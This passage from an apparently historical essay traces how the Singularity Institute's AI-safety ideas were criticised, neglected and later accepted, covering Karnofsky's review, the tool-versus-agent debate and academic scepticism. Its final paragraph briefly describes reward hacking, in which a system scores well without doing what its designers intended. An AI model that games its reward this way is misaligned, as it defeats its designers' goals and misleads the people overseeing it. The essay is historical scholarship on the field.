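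Karnofsky was also unimpressed by the organisation. He thought the institute should have won better endorsements for such momentous claims if it had argued them well. Its supporters pointed to Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, but he had seen no statement from either man agreeing with its specific views. The institute published little for the size of its staff, who seemed busier with blog posts and rationality training. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

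Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and accepted much of it. He said the complaints were generally either correct, especially about past management, or wrong but not yet clearly answered in writing. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he recalled that when he took over and phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had asked for their advice before. He also conceded the lack of endorsements, though he thought the pages in Russell and Norvig's textbook counted for more than a celebrity's name. The institute had won judgments against two former employees for the stolen money and tightened its controls.

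He and Yudkowsky disputed the argument about tools, replying that a tool could go wrong in hidden ways, that making one safe would take the same expertise as making an agent safe, and that even if six teams stopped at tools, a seventh would build an agent because agents are more powerful. One commenter, a systems administrator, wrote that in ordinary work a program that answers a question reliably soon gets permission to act on the answer. AI companies later did the same with language models, which began by answering questions and now carry out long tasks. Karnofsky was right that useful AI could start out as a tool, but people did go on to turn it into an agent, as the institute had predicted.

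Karnofsky's assessment is a better measure of the institute's standing than any citation count, because he had read most of what it had published and explained his reasons. It is still one person's view, and he judged the institute as a place to send money. He considered reducing the risk of human extinction a promising cause and meant to investigate it further. The dispute continued after the institute was renamed MIRI. In a comment on *What just happened*, a later retrospective on the field, one reader objects to the attention given to Karnofsky's errors, pointing out that for about as long as he made them, MIRI had planned to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team and perhaps one philosopher.

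### Why so few took it up

Chalmers blamed academics' resistance on the speculative flavour of the subject. He knew of exceptions, including the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana in 1999 and Stanford in 2000. The astronomer Martin Rees showed this resistance in *Our Final Century* (2003), where he placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the Singularity to belief in the Rapture. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, published in a book that Rees co-edited, Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) call this scepticism perfectly reasonable because the early ideas had no formal framework or evidence behind them. Eden is less forgiving, complaining that critics often attacked the plots of films and treated the whole debate as illegitimate.

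Many academics never opened the institute's texts because the texts seemed speculative. That doesn't explain why the philosophers who did read Chalmers wrote so little about an AI's goals, since they wrote at length about consciousness, which is hardly less speculative.

The institute's publishing habits also kept its work away from academics. Half of its entries in the bibliography for 2008 to 2011 were its own reports or web pages. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about AI built their own intellectual world, which freed them from academia's baggage but perhaps deprived them of some of its strengths. Russell and Norvig cited the text from a university press, so the venue probably mattered. But Chalmers published the argument in a journal and still drew few commentaries on safety. More journal articles would have brought the institute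 more readers, though perhaps not many more researchers.

The institute was linked to transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings with technology, through Kurzweil and the Summits, and this may have put other people off. *Whose Safety?* (2026) repeats an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that AI safety descends from transhumanism and several related movements, and through them from eugenics. Gleiberman, in a working paper on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, describes a strategy of turning transhumanist optimism into a message about safety while still promoting the same technologies. These writers mainly want to explain the ideas' later influence. Allen, Pigliucci and the AAAI panel gave other reasons for their doubts, so there is little evidence that transhumanism reduced academic support for the institute before 2014.

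Yudkowsky's early writing somewhat hurt the idea's credibility. *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017), a blog post about conversations with machine learning researchers, mentions one who disliked everything connected with Yudkowsky and cited his old essay on how to become a programmer of self-improving AI as the work of a crank. The blogger had at first thought the essay was a parody. But many of the other researchers did not know that anyone was trying to reduce the risks of superintelligence.

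For AI researchers, a bigger obstacle was probably that human-level AI seemed so far away. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) opens its catalogue of sceptics' arguments with the claim that superintelligence is too distant to worry about. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy oppose these arguments and mostly quote statements made after 2014, but the AAAI panel had reasoned similarly in 2009. The computer scientist Michael Littman made the same point by comparing work on AGI safety to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. This is a respectable reason to work on something else. If researchers held back because of it, we would expect their interest to rise as AI improved, and it did.

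When Karnofsky first met the idea in 2007, he wondered why so few people with relevant expertise were worried, and guessed that they had strong reasons they hadn't bothered to share. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, reports that he no longer believed this after getting to know the machine learning community. He had concluded instead that no academic field was responsible for the problem, because it combined technical and social questions and did not belong to any particular branch of computer science. The earlier reception fits this explanation well, since the machine ethicists, the AAAI panel and most of the philosophers concentrated on other questions.

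*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about safety research were also the least worried about catastrophe. This suggests that their lack of worry did not come from studying the arguments and rejecting them. But it may explain why they knew so little, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it.

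### Neglect, resistance or slow acceptance

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) won praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk and brought the subject to a much wider audience. The rapid improvement of neural networks since 2012 helped, as did a joint warning by Russell, Tegmark and Stephen Hawking, which *Diary of a Doomer* notes was published that April, some months before the book. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) treats a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico as the landmark, with new academic centres following from 2016.

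Historians who start from today's field tend to describe slow acceptance. Burden and colleagues describe the field maturing from pure speculation into a rigorous academic discipline. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) begins with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, then covers the researchers who turned their concerns into a technical programme. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) also traces the field's ideas to Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and Bostrom's 2014 book, but dates the formal field to the mid-2010s, when AI systems were coming into practical use. It also traces the field to older work in safety engineering and the ethics of technology, which developed independently of the institute.

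Sociologists have been more interested in the community than in its critics. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues describe a group that has grown since the early 2000s through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prizes. They say the group produced its own members and standards of evidence, so it could expand without first persuading established academics. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on their study to warn that members of such a close-knit group may come to think alike. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* says the ideas moved from computer science departments to a "peculiar subculture" around Yudkowsky in the 1980s and 1990s, though his institute did not exist until 2000.

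Eden's account most clearly describes resistance to Friendly AI, while Karnofsky's most clearly describes neglect. Neglect better describes most AI researchers, who could not resist an idea they had never heard of. Pigliucci and the writers in *The New Atlantis* did resist it, since they knew the argument and attacked it. Slow acceptance describes the years after 2014 better than the years before, but it can mislead even there, because the field did not adopt all of Friendly AI. The programme that *Mind the Gap!* describes came from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out five problems for machine learning researchers, including unwanted side effects and reward hacking. In reward hacking, a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Yudkowsky's galaxy of smiling faces is an extreme case, but researchers could study ordinary cases in systems they already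 had.
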